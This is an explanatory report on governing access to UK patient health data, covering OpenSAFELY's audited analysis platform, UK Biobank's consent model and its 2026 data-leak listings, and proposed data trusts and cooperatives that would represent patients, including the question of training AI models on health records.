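GP practices keep their records on systems run by software suppliers, the two largest of which are TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS). OpenSAFELY works inside these suppliers' data centres, so nobody has to copy the records into a new database. OpenSAFELY's technical guide describes the process:

1. A researcher writes a program that selects patients and calculates results, and tests it on dummy data, which are made-up records with the same structure as the real ones.
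2. The researcher submits the program, and the platform runs it on the real, pseudonymised records.
3. Through a secure viewer, the researcher sees the resulting tables and graphs, along with any error messages, but not the records.
4. The researcher asks to release particular results. Two trained checkers look for anything that could reveal a person, such as a table cell that counts a single patient, and approve each file, ask for changes or reject it.
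5. The approved results leave the data centre.

The platform publishes a log entry for every run. Researchers may keep the program private while they develop it, but they must publish it with their results. If they never finish the project, they must publish the program within 12 months of running it on real records.

OpenSAFELY's developers assume that pseudonymised records can still identify people. The searcher who looked for her neighbour by hospital dates could not browse the records here. She could write a program to find the one matching patient, and she might glimpse the result in the viewer, where researchers' results appear before the checkers review them. But the checkers should refuse to release it, and the log would record that she had run the program.

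### From application to published result

In 2026, HDR UK and GSK, the drug company that makes the shingles vaccine, applied to study whether eligibility for the vaccine reduces dementia. On 8 June, NHS England asked for advice from its Profession Advisory Group, the GP representatives who never reviewed Foresight, and the group supported the study on 23 June. According to NHS England's minutes, *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026), the representatives thought the public benefit was clear and expected good data, because practices record vaccinations and dementia diagnoses reliably. They also suggested checking the records for shingles attacks, which may themselves improve immunity.

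If NHS England gives final approval, the team can write its program, which might compare people born just before and just after the cut-off date for the vaccine, who should otherwise be similar. Each run on real records will appear in the log, and the checkers will review the tables the team wants to publish. The team will also have to publish its code with the finished paper, as completed projects have done. For example, the page for a paper on school-age children and COVID-19 links to its code and to every version the researchers ran.

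The history of the code is particularly useful when a sponsor has an interest in the result. Suppose a team tried ten age ranges and reported only the one in which a vaccine looked best. Readers of an ordinary paper might never know, but readers of an OpenSAFELY study could find the other nine in the code history and ask about them. They might not get the results for those ranges, because OpenSAFELY's data access policy does not make all preliminary results public by default. One reason is that small differences between successive tables can identify a person.

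### What an outsider can check

A data use register relies on staff to write complete and accurate entries. The register entry for the agreement behind Foresight did not describe the model, and the official assessment of the Palantir platform left out the company's access to identifiable data. On OpenSAFELY, researchers can analyse records only by submitting a program, and each submission creates a log entry. The OpenSAFELY Directions, a ministerial order of 2025, also set out the minimum that NHS England should publish about each query. As quoted by Pulse, this includes the code, the approved results, their purpose, and the names of the organisations and lead analysts.

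medConfidential wants to go further and show patients in the NHS App how their data are used. The three methods compare as follows.

| | Data use register | OpenSAFELY's log | Personal list in the NHS App (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Who may use which data, and why | Each analysis, who ran it and when, and in time the code | Projects that used the patient's record |
| Where entries come from | Staff write them | The platform creates them when a program runs | The NHS would have to build a system to compile them |
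| Can a patient tell whether her record was used? | Rarely | Only by working through the selection rules in the code | Yes |
| Main weakness | The real use may differ from the entry | Few patients can read code | Patients may not look, and the list would itself be sensitive |

A few developers can query the pseudonymised records directly to maintain the platform, and OpenSAFELY's *Type One Opt Outs* states that these queries do not appear in the public log. The suppliers record them in their own audit files, and the rules forbid developers from using this access for research. Outsiders have to trust that developers follow this rule and that the published program is the one that ran. An independent auditor with access to the suppliers' files could check both.

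A patient who never reads the log can still benefit if a campaigner, journalist or rival researcher does, and researchers who know that others may read their code have a reason to stay within their approval. But this protection depends on people with the skill and time to check the log and code. *The power and promise of transparency* (Laverty, Jones and colleagues, 2024) also cites research warning that publishing complex information can leave individuals with the burden of interpreting it and no power to act on what they find.

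### Support from doctors, campaigners and juries

The GP bodies came to support OpenSAFELY after following its development. In a letter to the project's director, the BMA (2022) backed its use beyond COVID-19 on certain conditions, including a clear legal basis. The Joint GP IT Committee (2023), which represents the BMA and the RCGP, called for a ministerial direction to allow this and noted that it had been represented on the oversight board. medConfidential (2025) writes that the platform "can and does" meet its tests of being consensual, safe and transparent. These organisations know the design well, and their endorsements of it carry weight because they opposed earlier national collections of GP data.

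The best evidence of public support comes from three citizens' juries of 18 people each, held online in spring 2021. Over eight days, the jurors heard from 11 expert witnesses about three pandemic data projects. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that 77% very much supported the decision to introduce OpenSAFELY, compared with 38% for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, a central collection of data. It also reports that 87% favoured continuing OpenSAFELY for as long as it was valuable, compared with 58% for the Data Store. The same jurors judged both projects, so the gap suggests they cared about how a system works as well as what it is for.

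Only 6% of jurors wanted the minister or organisation responsible for a project to decide its future. Most wanted an independent body of experts and lay people to review it. But the health secretary decided to extend OpenSAFELY, and NHS England, which runs the service, decides on the projects.

### Expansion beyond COVID-19

Gray (2025) explains in *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* that the Directions opened the platform to research on any health topic, and to clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance. This wider service is a pilot that runs until 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it.

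According to minutes published by OpenSAFELY (2026), more than 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the service by January 2026. Researchers could not use all of those practices' records, because access to Optum's data was closed that month while the company and NHS England negotiated funding. Patients whose practices use neither supplier are not included.

Researchers could apply to use OpenSAFELY from 23 February to 30 April 2026. *OpenSAFELY news* (2026), from the Bennett Institute, the Oxford team that develops the platform, promised decisions by the end of May, but the GP advisers were still reviewing applications in August. Those they supported included studies of bowel cancer testing and of blood thinners for people with kidney disease. Researchers pay £25,000 a year for each project. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* calls this an interim charge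 while NHS England works out what the service costs. A large university can afford this more easily than a small charity.

### Why it cannot train large models

OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, rules out neural networks, language models and generative AI, along with simpler machine learning methods such as random forests. The policy takes into account computing costs, privacy risks, the difficulty of checking results, and the views of patients and GPs. Researchers can request an exception if they need such a method as an intermediate step, such as matching similar patients, and do not want to release its output.

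The most fundamental of these obstacles is that models are hard to check. A trained person can notice a count of one in a table, but cannot inspect a model's parameters in the same way. A public log would not solve this, because it would show which records a developer had used for training but not which ones the model had memorised. The platform would also be of little use for training on scans or doctors' notes. Londonwide LMCs' *OpenSAFELY data extraction*, written for London's GPs, states that the platform contains only coded GP data, without free text or images.

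In June 2026, the GP advisers asked whether the machine learning in a University of Bristol application complied with the policy, but they postponed the discussion to July, according to NHS England's minutes. medConfidential argues that researchers could build and test models inside secure environments as long as only the findings leave. NHS England could amend the policy to allow this. OpenSAFELY is good evidence that researchers can do large statistical studies in public, but it has not yet tested whether the same approach would work for training AI.

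### Which opt-outs count

Whether patients can keep their records out of OpenSAFELY research depends on which opt-out they have registered. The platform excludes anyone who has registered a type 1 opt-out with their GP practice. Its public code does this by automatically adding a condition to each research query. Before this rule took effect in June 2023, the pandemic service could use these patients' records, and some older projects continued to do so until as late as September 2024.

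The national data opt-out usually does not apply to OpenSAFELY. NHS England's privacy notice, *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service pilot*, gives two reasons: the Directions legally oblige NHS England to run the service, and researchers receive only anonymous totals. Individual projects can apply the opt-out as an exception.

Because of this default, researchers had to justify respecting patients' refusals in August 2026. A University of Nottingham team studying a bowel cancer test proposed to leave out patients with a national opt-out. According to NHS England's minutes, the GP advisers supported the study subject to confirmation that this had been decided in its ethics approval, and otherwise wanted to know the team's reasons. Including everyone has a scientific justification, since uneven opt-outs can bias results, but patients who used the national opt-out to keep their data out of research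 are unlikely to expect to be included. In April, NHS England's data advisory group had repeated its advice to review how OpenSAFELY projects handle opt-outs (NHS England, 2026). medConfidential's description of the platform as consensual therefore fits people with a type 1 opt-out much better than those with only the national one.

### Who decides and who gains

NHS England makes the final decision on research projects after advice from the GP representatives and its data advisory group. At the three GP meetings on 23 June, 30 June and 11 August, the representatives supported nine applications, held two back for more information and rejected none. Much of their advice was about data quality, but they sometimes spoke up for patients. They told the London Borough of Camden, which wanted to study end-of-life care, that patients "must not be seen as a burden to the system".

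The doctors have more power over the use of GP records for planning services. NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services* says that representatives of both the BMA and the RCGP must approve each such project. Practices also have some leverage because they must activate the service themselves, although an official notice requires them to provide access.

Patients have no comparable vote. OpenSAFELY consults a group of patients and holds public workshops, and its oversight group includes a patient representative, who missed the January 2026 meeting. The BMA and RCGP representatives who advised on projects in June also sit on the oversight group, so they know the platform well, but there are fewer independent checks than the number of committees suggests. The ICO can stop unlawful processing, but no outside body can block a lawful project only because its terms are unfair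 to patients.

The terms for companies are unsettled. The GP advisers supported the shingles study, which has a commercial sponsor, but in June 2026 they were still discussing what rules should apply to sponsors and to companies that apply on their own. NHS England had put the question to a public panel in April. Its *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026) record that members wanted public benefit to be the main test, and that they noted the NHS receives no financial return when companies use its data to develop profitable products. The £25,000 fee is not such a return, because it pays for the service. If the shingles study finds that the vaccine prevents dementia, patients and doctors everywhere will benefit from the knowledge, but GSK may also sell more vaccine. NHS England could ask for a discount in return, but the approval process doesn't require one.

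### Showing patients the uses of their own data

The simplest version of medConfidential's proposal would show every NHS App user the same list of projects, with a short explanation of each. This would be a register in a more convenient place. It would reach more people than a page of code, although experience with the Australian consent platforms suggests that many would not open it without a prompt.

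A personal list would be more informative but harder to build. The NHS would have to record which patients each program selected and link their codes back to their names, a step that OpenSAFELY's research does not need. An entry for a study of people with HIV would also reveal the diagnosis to anyone who saw the list on the patient's phone. Broader descriptions would reduce that risk but give the patient less information.

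Either list would be more useful if it let patients opt out of individual projects. At present, a patient who objects to one OpenSAFELY study has to register a type 1 opt-out with her GP practice, which removes her record from all the other studies too.

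## UK Biobank: broad consent and control after access is granted

Unlike most patients in the earlier cases, everyone who joined UK Biobank, a British research charity, was asked for consent. Between 2006 and 2010 about 500,000 people visited its assessment centres, answered questions about their health and habits, gave biological samples and signed a consent form. Their consent has not settled whether every use of the data is legitimate. In April 2026 sellers on a Chinese shopping website offered records from the project, and much of the argument since then has been about what happens to data after researchers get access.

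### What the volunteers agreed to

According to the report that UK Biobank's Oversight Committee wrote after the sale listings (UK Biobank, 2026), volunteers agreed that UK Biobank could follow their health through their medical records, and that researchers around the world could use their data for "health-related research in the public interest". Companies and foreign researchers would get access on the same terms as British universities. The consent form could not have named particular projects, because researchers had no access until 2012. This broad consent is narrower than consent to "scientific research", which the EU's data protection regulators consider too vague, but broader than consent to cancer research, which they consider specific enough.

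Volunteers can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, at one of three levels. The mildest, which about 10,000 people have chosen, only stops UK Biobank from contacting them. The strongest ends all future research on their data, and UK Biobank then deletes the data and disposes of their samples. About 2,000 people, or 0.4%, have withdrawn fully. Another 57,000 have died and can no longer withdraw.

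### Checks before and after approval

An institution that wants data must have a record of health research, and UK Biobank's staff check each researcher's background. The application must explain how the project relates to health and why it is in the public interest. Ethox, an ethics centre at the University of Oxford, reviews applications, and UK Biobank's access committee refers some of them to its ethics advisers or to a group of participants. Researchers don't need separate ethics approval, because UK Biobank's approval covers them.

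Approved institutions sign a contract that they cannot negotiate. They may use the data only for the approved project and may not sell them or pass them on. They must publish their findings and return the results to UK Biobank for others to use. UK Biobank puts a summary of every project on its website, which serves as a data use register.

In 2016 and 2017, the access committee loosened the condition that researchers receive only data selected for a specific question. Researchers can now also get general data sets and search them for patterns, which suits AI developers.

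After approving a project, UK Biobank relies heavily on what institutions report. Each institution declares every year that it is complying with the contract, and UK Biobank staff compare its papers and patents with the approved project. This comparison can expose researchers who publish work outside their approval, but not those who misuse the data and publish nothing.

### Delphi-2M and a volunteer from 2008

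The AI model Delphi-2M learned from the records of about 400,000 participants. According to Lyu and colleagues, it uses a person's past diagnoses to predict which of more than 1,000 diseases will come next and when. Like Comet and Foresight, it treats a medical history as a sequence of events. To predict the timing, it estimates a rate for each disease. Suppose it estimates a 60-year-old woman's rates as 0.02 a year for diabetes and 0.08 a year for all other diseases together. The total is 0.1 a year, so if the rates stay constant, her next diagnosis will come after ten years on average, with a one in five chance that it is diabetes.

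Someone who signed the form in 2008 could have foreseen this purpose, because doctors already used calculators to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, and Delphi-2M does something similar for many more diseases. But she could hardly have foreseen the privacy risk from a neural network, which, unlike a simple calculator, can memorise parts of individual records. UK Biobank's committee, writing about AI models in general rather than Delphi-2M, sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and wants a faster review of the problem. Withdrawing now would not affect models already trained on her record.

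Another team adapted Delphi-2M's design and trained it on data from 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, without needing any UK Biobank data. Sharing the design in this way does not put UK Biobank participants' records at risk, but sharing the trained model could expose them. The broad consent therefore covers the research better than it covers the release of the trained model.

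UK Biobank could also ask its volunteers again about AI training, explaining the new risk and letting them refuse that use while staying in the study. It can hardly argue that telling them is impractical, because after the sale listings it emailed about 313,000 participants and posted letters to another 112,000, all within ten days.

### Insurers and GP records

In November 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given insurance-sector firms access to data, although the project had promised in its early years that insurers would get none. UK Biobank replied that the promise dated from before recruitment, and that the information volunteers had when they joined was newer and allowed companies to do health-related research. The reports led 31 people to withdraw, according to UK Biobank's committee.

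The reply is a fair reading of the consent, but it leaves a lot to UK Biobank's judgement. An insurer could use a disease-prediction tool to encourage customers to see a doctor, or to charge them more. A volunteer might think only the first use is health-related research in the public interest, but she has no say in how UK Biobank applies that phrase.

UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to the use of their GP records, but researchers were still waiting for the data, which GP practices control. UK Biobank says a government notice now prepares for the transfer of coded GP data from England. In 2025, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep these data off UK Biobank's research platform until UK Biobank could check what researchers take out.

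The national data opt-out does not apply to studies that patients have agreed to join. Volunteers who registered an opt-out after joining UK Biobank may expect it to keep their GP records out of the study, but they would probably have to withdraw from UK Biobank itself.

### Copies outside UK Biobank's control

From 2012 to 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded de-identified data to their own systems. This was normal practice at the time. Their contracts required them to delete the data when a project ended, but about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they did.

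UK Biobank opened an online research platform in 2021, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to download. In 2024 it moved nearly all new work there, but existing projects could keep their copies of the data until their contracts ended. About 1,200 such projects were still running in April 2026.

#### Accidental leaks

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with it. An investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such cases on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*. UK Biobank says it now trains researchers, scans for misplaced data every day and penalises those responsible, and that it suspended a major American university over one researcher's carelessness. It says it knows of no participant who has been identified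 without their cooperation. medConfidential, however, wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that "safeguards promised in theory are undermined in practice".

#### The sale listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank had not detected this through its monitoring. Its staff found more than 160 related listings, most of which offered either statistics that were already public or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer participants' records.

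| Hospital to which UK Biobank traced the listing | What the seller offered | The hospital's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | A postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participants' data | The data set it obtained from the seller was not its own; nobody has explained the screenshot |
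| Tongji Hospital | Tables with some health outcomes | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |

The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether a results file contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the records and then exported them. It estimates that checking every file by hand would have taken more than 80 full-time staff.

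The Next Web's headline is misleading, because the committee found only tables for sale and states that researchers could never download whole genome sequences. The tables could still reveal a lot. The European's *UK Biobank and the great British data gamble* lists month and year of birth, dates of visits to assessment centres and mental health among the details reportedly on offer. A visit date could single someone out, as the neighbour's hospital dates did in the earlier example.

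Alibaba removed the listings with support from the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank banned the three hospitals in the table, along with a partner of the Beijing hospital, and on 23 April it closed the platform to all researchers at the British government's request. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, although its contractor obtained an extract from one listing. The committee acknowledges that its account depends on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, and that there was little chance to verify it. The committee included outside experts, but its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the executives it interviewed.

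By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed that they were withdrawing, fewer than one in 2,500 of those UK Biobank had contacted. Most volunteers may still support the project, but some may have realised that withdrawing would not bring back copies that had already leaked. According to the committee, participants were most upset about hearing the news from the media first.

### What control over later use would require

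A review before access could not have prevented the listings on its own, as Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (2026), because the hospitals had already passed one. They accept that companies and foreign researchers should be able to use health data under approved conditions. They want oversight to continue for as long as the data are in use, and set four priorities:

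1. The organisation that holds the data keeps its powers after approval. It requires reports, logs what researchers do, checks results before releasing them and can suspend access during an investigation.
2. Funders and regulators require a plan for controlling later use before they give money or approval.
3. Researchers work in secure systems that limit exports of raw data but are convenient enough that people don't look for ways around them.
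4. The public can look up who is using the data and why.

UK Biobank already had parts of this, including annual reports, a contractual right to audit institutions and public project summaries. It lacked a check on files leaving the platform, which would probably have caught the exported tables. Such a check can't remove older downloads, so UK Biobank is using access to the platform as leverage. It limits access to institutions that have confirmed deleting the data from finished projects, according to *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a message from its chief executive to researchers. This may work on institutions that need more data, but those that have finished their research have less reason to comply.

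When the platform reopens, researchers will not be able to export any results at first. Staff will then check a limited number by hand, until an automated system takes over in 2027. UK Biobank has put out a tender for software that rates each file red, amber or green. Trained models will be harder to rate than tables. Inoue and Viberg Johansson suggest that model training may need closer oversight than routine research. UK Biobank could test each model before release by trying to extract records from it, or keep models on the platform, as NHS England did with Foresight.

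Inoue and Viberg Johansson also question whether it is enough to reassure volunteers that the data were de-identified. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who judges a flow of information by the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. The volunteers gave their data for research, so selling it on a shopping site violates those expectations even if no buyer can identify anyone.

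### The five questions before and after access

| Question | When UK Biobank approves a project | After researchers get the data |
|---|---|---|
| Can participants see the use? | Yes, in a public summary | Only partly: UK Biobank itself needed a tip-off to find the listings |
| Can they refuse it with effect? | They can leave the study, but cannot refuse only companies or AI training | Not reliably, because copies and trained models may remain |
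| Do they share in the decision? | A participant group advises on some applications | It advised on how to tell participants about the listings |
| Can an independent body stop it? | Ethox and the ethics advisers can only advise | Yes: the platform closed at the government's request |
| Do the gains return to them? | The project must be in the public interest | Researchers must publish and return their results, but companies can profit from products |

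Outside bodies have unusual power here because UK Biobank relies on them for health records. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says that reopening depends on assurance from security experts and approval from the public bodies that supply the records. UK Biobank had planned to start reopening the platform in September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that a security company had cleared the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to an event on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening. Participants have no comparable power. Even Inoue and Viberg Johansson have them give views and feedback, and leave decisions about access to others.

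Companies have helped make the data more valuable by paying part of the cost of sequencing the volunteers' samples. Bio-IT World's *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (2024) names Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson as the consortium behind the work. They could use the platform from late 2020, most of a year before other researchers. Approved researchers everywhere could then study the same sequences, so the public got something substantial in return. But volunteers who expected their data to lead to affordable medicines have no assurance that it will, because the access test does not cover what a company will charge.

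## Data trusts and cooperatives: the General Practice Data Trust proposal

UK Biobank's volunteers can leave the study, but they cannot make their participation conditional on affordable medicines. The million people who opted out of the 2021 GP data programme could not set conditions either, because nobody represented them. A data trust would give such people trustees to represent them, who could refuse a company access to their data or grant it only on terms that benefit patients. Researchers at the University of Manchester have worked out how a trust might manage English GP records, but the trust is only a proposal.

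### Pooling data rights

The idea owes much to *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by Delacroix, a lawyer, and Lawrence, a machine learning researcher. They start by observing that people have legal rights over their data but seldom use them. In one study they cite, some large organisations had never received a request for personal data, although people had had the right to see their own data for more than 15 years. Using these rights takes time and knowledge, and one person's request rarely changes what an organisation does.

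In trust law, trustees hold something valuable and must manage it for other people's benefit. Delacroix and Lawrence would apply this to data rights:

1. People place their rights under the GDPR, such as the rights to obtain, move and erase their data, in the hands of trustees.
2. The trust's founding terms state its aims. One trust might favour medical research, while another might try to keep risks as low as possible or earn money for its members.
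3. The trustees negotiate with organisations that hold or want the data. They can direct data to projects they approve of and demand erasure from organisations that break the terms.
4. Members who dislike the results can move to another trust.

The trust does not have to store any records itself. Its trustees could concentrate on the terms of use and either leave the data where they are or pay another organisation to keep them secure.

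The trustees would owe members undivided loyalty, a stricter duty than taking reasonable care. If members sued, the trustees would have to prove that they had acted properly, and a court could enforce the trust. Trustees may receive a salary but may not let their own interests conflict with those of the members. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject proposals to make technology companies the trustees of their users' data. A company with shareholders would have a conflict of interest like that of a doctor who owns shares in the maker of the drugs she prescribes. DeepMind's Independent Reviewers, whom the company chose and could dismiss, owed patients no comparable duty.

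In principle, a trust could reduce all three forms of power asymmetry. Trustees could study contracts and privacy risks that few patients have time to understand, and check whether developers keep their promises. They could also bargain. Losing one patient would hardly affect the Mayo Clinic's X-ray model, but trustees acting for 300,000 of the patients in its data could threaten to remove 40% of them. Whether patients would gain a share in decisions depends on the trust's terms. Delacroix and Lawrence would allow some trusts to consult their members continually and others to leave nearly everything to the trustees.

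Patients would also choose a trust before they needed one. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that researchers often ask for consent when someone is facing a serious diagnosis, which is a bad time to think about data sharing.

### What people in the Manchester pilot wanted

The General Practice Data Trust pilot, funded from April to December 2022, examined why people had opted out of the 2021 programme and whether a trust would change their minds. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports that 184 patients and 86 GPs answered surveys. According to the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Pilot Study*, the patient survey was for people who had opted out. The team also interviewed 18 people, 10 of them patients, and held two online focus groups with 22 participants.

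About half of the focus group participants had opted out or said they would have done so. Some who came forward had tried to opt out but turned out not to have succeeded.

Secrecy was one of the main complaints. One participant compared the 2021 programme to "a thief coming into the house". Others feared that private companies were gradually taking over the NHS, and objected to anyone profiting from their records. Clinical Services Journal's *Patients happy to share data but want greater control* adds that participants doubted whether organisations, including the NHS, would record their data accurately. But according to Patient Safety Learning, some would have shared their data if they had known more about the programme.

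Bowden, Devaney and Cunningham, three members of the team, report that everyone the team interviewed about opting out wanted to contribute to research. A key objection was having to share either all of their data or none. If these interviewees are typical, many people who opt out object to the terms of data sharing, which a trust could negotiate, rather than to research itself.

Participants generally liked the idea of a trust. The Patient Information Forum reports that they wanted patients to serve as trustees alongside experts in medicine and data security. They also thought it could go wrong, for example by having "a compliant board of trustees" or by becoming one more isolated body that did as it pleased.

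The evidence is thin. Redhead and colleagues leave the survey results out of their article, so it relies mainly on interviews and focus groups with 40 people. The focus group participants joined through a patient charity's newsletter, and at least 10 of them had a professional or voluntary role in health, care or a related field. Most of the GPs were too busy to be interviewed, although the trust could not work without them.

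In a second phase, the team built a prototype dashboard on which patients could choose the types of research they would support and later see what each project had achieved. Members of a patient data group who tried it liked the feedback and the extra control, but doubted that most people knew enough to choose well. For example, someone might refuse to share data because they feared it would reach insurers, without knowing about the safeguards against this. Bowden and colleagues concluded that the country needs a public education campaign "on a vast scale".

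Trustees are useful because patients do not have to judge every project themselves, but many participants in the pilot wanted to. A trust could let the trustees decide by default and offer the dashboard to those who want it. The Australian consent platforms suggest that most people would keep the default, so the trustees' judgement would matter more than the dashboard.

### A charity with voting members

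Redhead and colleagues propose setting up the trust as a charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form available in England since 2013. It can sign contracts and employ staff in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts beyond any fixed amount they have agreed to pay. An ordinary company would be less suitable because its directors owe their loyalty to the company itself.

In the version the team prefers, the voting membership is wider than the board of trustees:

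| Group | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who contribute data | Withdraw their data | They have a vote only if they also join as members |
| Voting members | Appoint and remove trustees, amend the constitution, close the charity | They cannot run the charity or negotiate its contracts |
| Trustees | Set the strategy, oversee the staff, decide on access and fees | They must avoid conflicts of interest and are usually unpaid |
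| Access committee | Approve researchers and set terms, if the trustees delegate this | It needs at least two people, including a trustee, and the trustees review its work |
| Regulator | Enforce charity law | The Charity Commission probably lacks the resources for a body this large |

Members could include GPs and representatives of practices as well as patients. The trust could exclude drug companies, but Redhead and colleagues think it might do better to admit them as a separate class of member and charge them a fee. Many of the pilot's participants would probably have disliked this, particularly if the companies could vote. Companies could apply for data without being members.

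Several rules are meant to stop a small group from dominating the board. The constitution can limit trustees' terms, make them retire in rotation and reserve seats for particular groups, such as patients. Members can remove a trustee through a fair procedure. Trustees who take unauthorised payments may have to repay them.

An important difference from Delacroix and Lawrence's model is that the trustees would owe their loyalty to the general public, because charity trustees serve the charity's beneficiaries and here those would be the public. They might therefore have good reason to approve a project that offers large benefits to future patients but carries some privacy risk for the people in the data. Trustees who served only those people might refuse it. Members also have a legal duty to vote for whatever they honestly think best advances the charity's purpose, so they could not run the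 trust just to get the best deal for themselves.

This makes the trust a weaker defender of its members but a fairer way to manage a resource that everyone may need. Charitable status alone gives patients little power, since participants in UK Biobank, also a charity, only advise. In the Manchester proposal, patients' power would come from the votes and the right to withdraw.

### An AI company asks for access

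Suppose the trust covers 500,000 patients, of whom 20,000 have joined as voting members. A company wants to use the patients' coded GP records to train a model that predicts which people with diabetes will develop kidney failure. It plans to sell the model to health services.

1. The company applies to the access committee, which might consist of two trustees, three patients, a GP and a data security specialist.
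2. The committee checks that the applicants are genuine researchers and that the project is health research in the public interest. The company may make a profit, but the trust could not justify a project that benefited nobody else.
3. The committee sets terms. Redhead and colleagues suggest a higher fee for commercial users, open publication of the findings and a licence for the NHS to use the resulting product. The committee could also require the company to train the model in a secure data environment and test it for memorised records before taking it away.
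4. If the company accepts, the trust signs a contract with it. If it refuses, it does not get the data from the trust.
5. The GP practices, which are the data controllers, provide the records of patients who have not excluded themselves.

A member who objects to any commercial use could first try to keep her own record out. A dashboard like the prototype would let her refuse companies while still supporting university research. Otherwise, she would have to withdraw from the trust. Either way, she would need to act before training starts, so the trust would have to announce the project in advance.

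She could also try to change the decision for everyone, by campaigning for trustees who oppose commercial deals or by proposing an amendment to the constitution. She could argue that such deals damage research by driving patients away. If she lost the vote, the company could still train its model on other people's records, because a collective decision can give each member a say but not a veto.

The terms the trust can secure depend on its bargaining position. A company that could buy similar records elsewhere might reject the NHS licence, and the trustees would then have to decide whether the project was worth approving without it.

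### Cooperatives and data altruism organisations

No GP data trust exists to test these arrangements, but related organisations have been recruiting people for years. A data cooperative collects data from its members and acts for them. According to *Data cooperative*, an encyclopaedic article in a policy journal, a cooperative's board has a fiduciary responsibility to the members but owes its first loyalty to the cooperative. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* describes how cooperatives could negotiate terms on patients' behalf.

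MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, lets people keep their health data in encrypted accounts and decide which studies may use the data. MIDATA's *Cooperative* says that account holders can become members and govern the organisation at a general assembly. A *New York Times* article quoted in MIDATA's *My Data* says that members elect an ethics board to review researchers' requests. Patients have more formal power in MIDATA than in any of the hospital projects described earlier. But neither page gives the number of members, so it is hard to tell how much bargaining power they have.

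Salus Coop, created in Barcelona in 2017, invites people to donate data to research under a licence that sets conditions on its use. In its early work, 600 people judged more than 8,000 scenarios. The slides by SalusCoop report how often they agreed to donate:

| Research on chronic or rare diseases | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|
| By a public body or university, with open results | 87% |
| By a private organisation, with open results | 72% |
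| By a public body or university, with closed results | 64% |

Keeping the results secret put people off more than involving a private organisation did. Offering money made no difference. People who answer a data cooperative's questions are probably unusually willing to share, but the comparison supports the Manchester team's idea of requiring companies to publish. Salus Coop has made some use of its model, and Vall d'Hebron, a Barcelona hospital, agreed to work with it on COVID-19 research using donated data. The slides do not include the number of people who have joined.

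The EU tried to encourage such donations through its Data Governance Act, which created a public register of data altruism organisations. These are non-profit bodies through which people can volunteer data for purposes such as healthcare, with no reward beyond compensation for their costs. *Data altruism and the “consent” question* (2025), a review of 60 publications, argues that the scheme could make consent to research more consistent across Europe. However, data altruism is not itself a legal basis for processing personal data, so these organisations still need valid consent under the GDPR.

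Few organisations have registered as data-altruism bodies in the EU. One of the first was DATALOG, a Barcelona association described by the Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2026). In early 2026, Law Society Gazette's *CCPC registers first ‘data-altruism’ body* reported that an Irish organisation, whose work concerns electricity tariffs, had become only the fourth. The European Commission has since dropped its planned rulebook for the scheme because of low uptake, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake*.

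These experiments show that people can set up such bodies and write fair rules for them, but not yet that a large enough share of patients will join for a hospital or an AI company to need their agreement.

### Can patients hand over their rights?

Some lawyers have argued that a data trust is impossible because data are not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees can hold rights instead. When trustees manage a bank account, for example, they hold a right to be paid by the bank rather than the cash itself.

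Delacroix and Lawrence see a more serious legal problem in Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets people authorise a non-profit body to lodge complaints and go to court for them but does not mention the rights to obtain, move or erase data. They conclude that governments would have to change the law before patients could give these rights to trustees, and they think a member state could make this change without breaching EU law.

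Even then, the rights might not give trustees much leverage over hospitals. The right to move data applies only if the controller relies on consent or a contract, and hospitals often use another legal basis for research. The research exception to the right to erasure rarely justifies keeping one patient's record, but it could justify keeping 300,000. A hospital might therefore have to grant individual erasure requests but be allowed to refuse them when trustees made them all together, even though trustees would need that many requests to have bargaining power.

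The Manchester proposal depends less on these rights, because patients would agree to contribute their data and the trust would control access by contract. Some organisations help people use their rights together without taking over those rights. *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship* (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers request their data from companies and pools the results. Its founders had earlier won a case against Uber at the UK Supreme Court.

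### Hospitals and practices still hold the records

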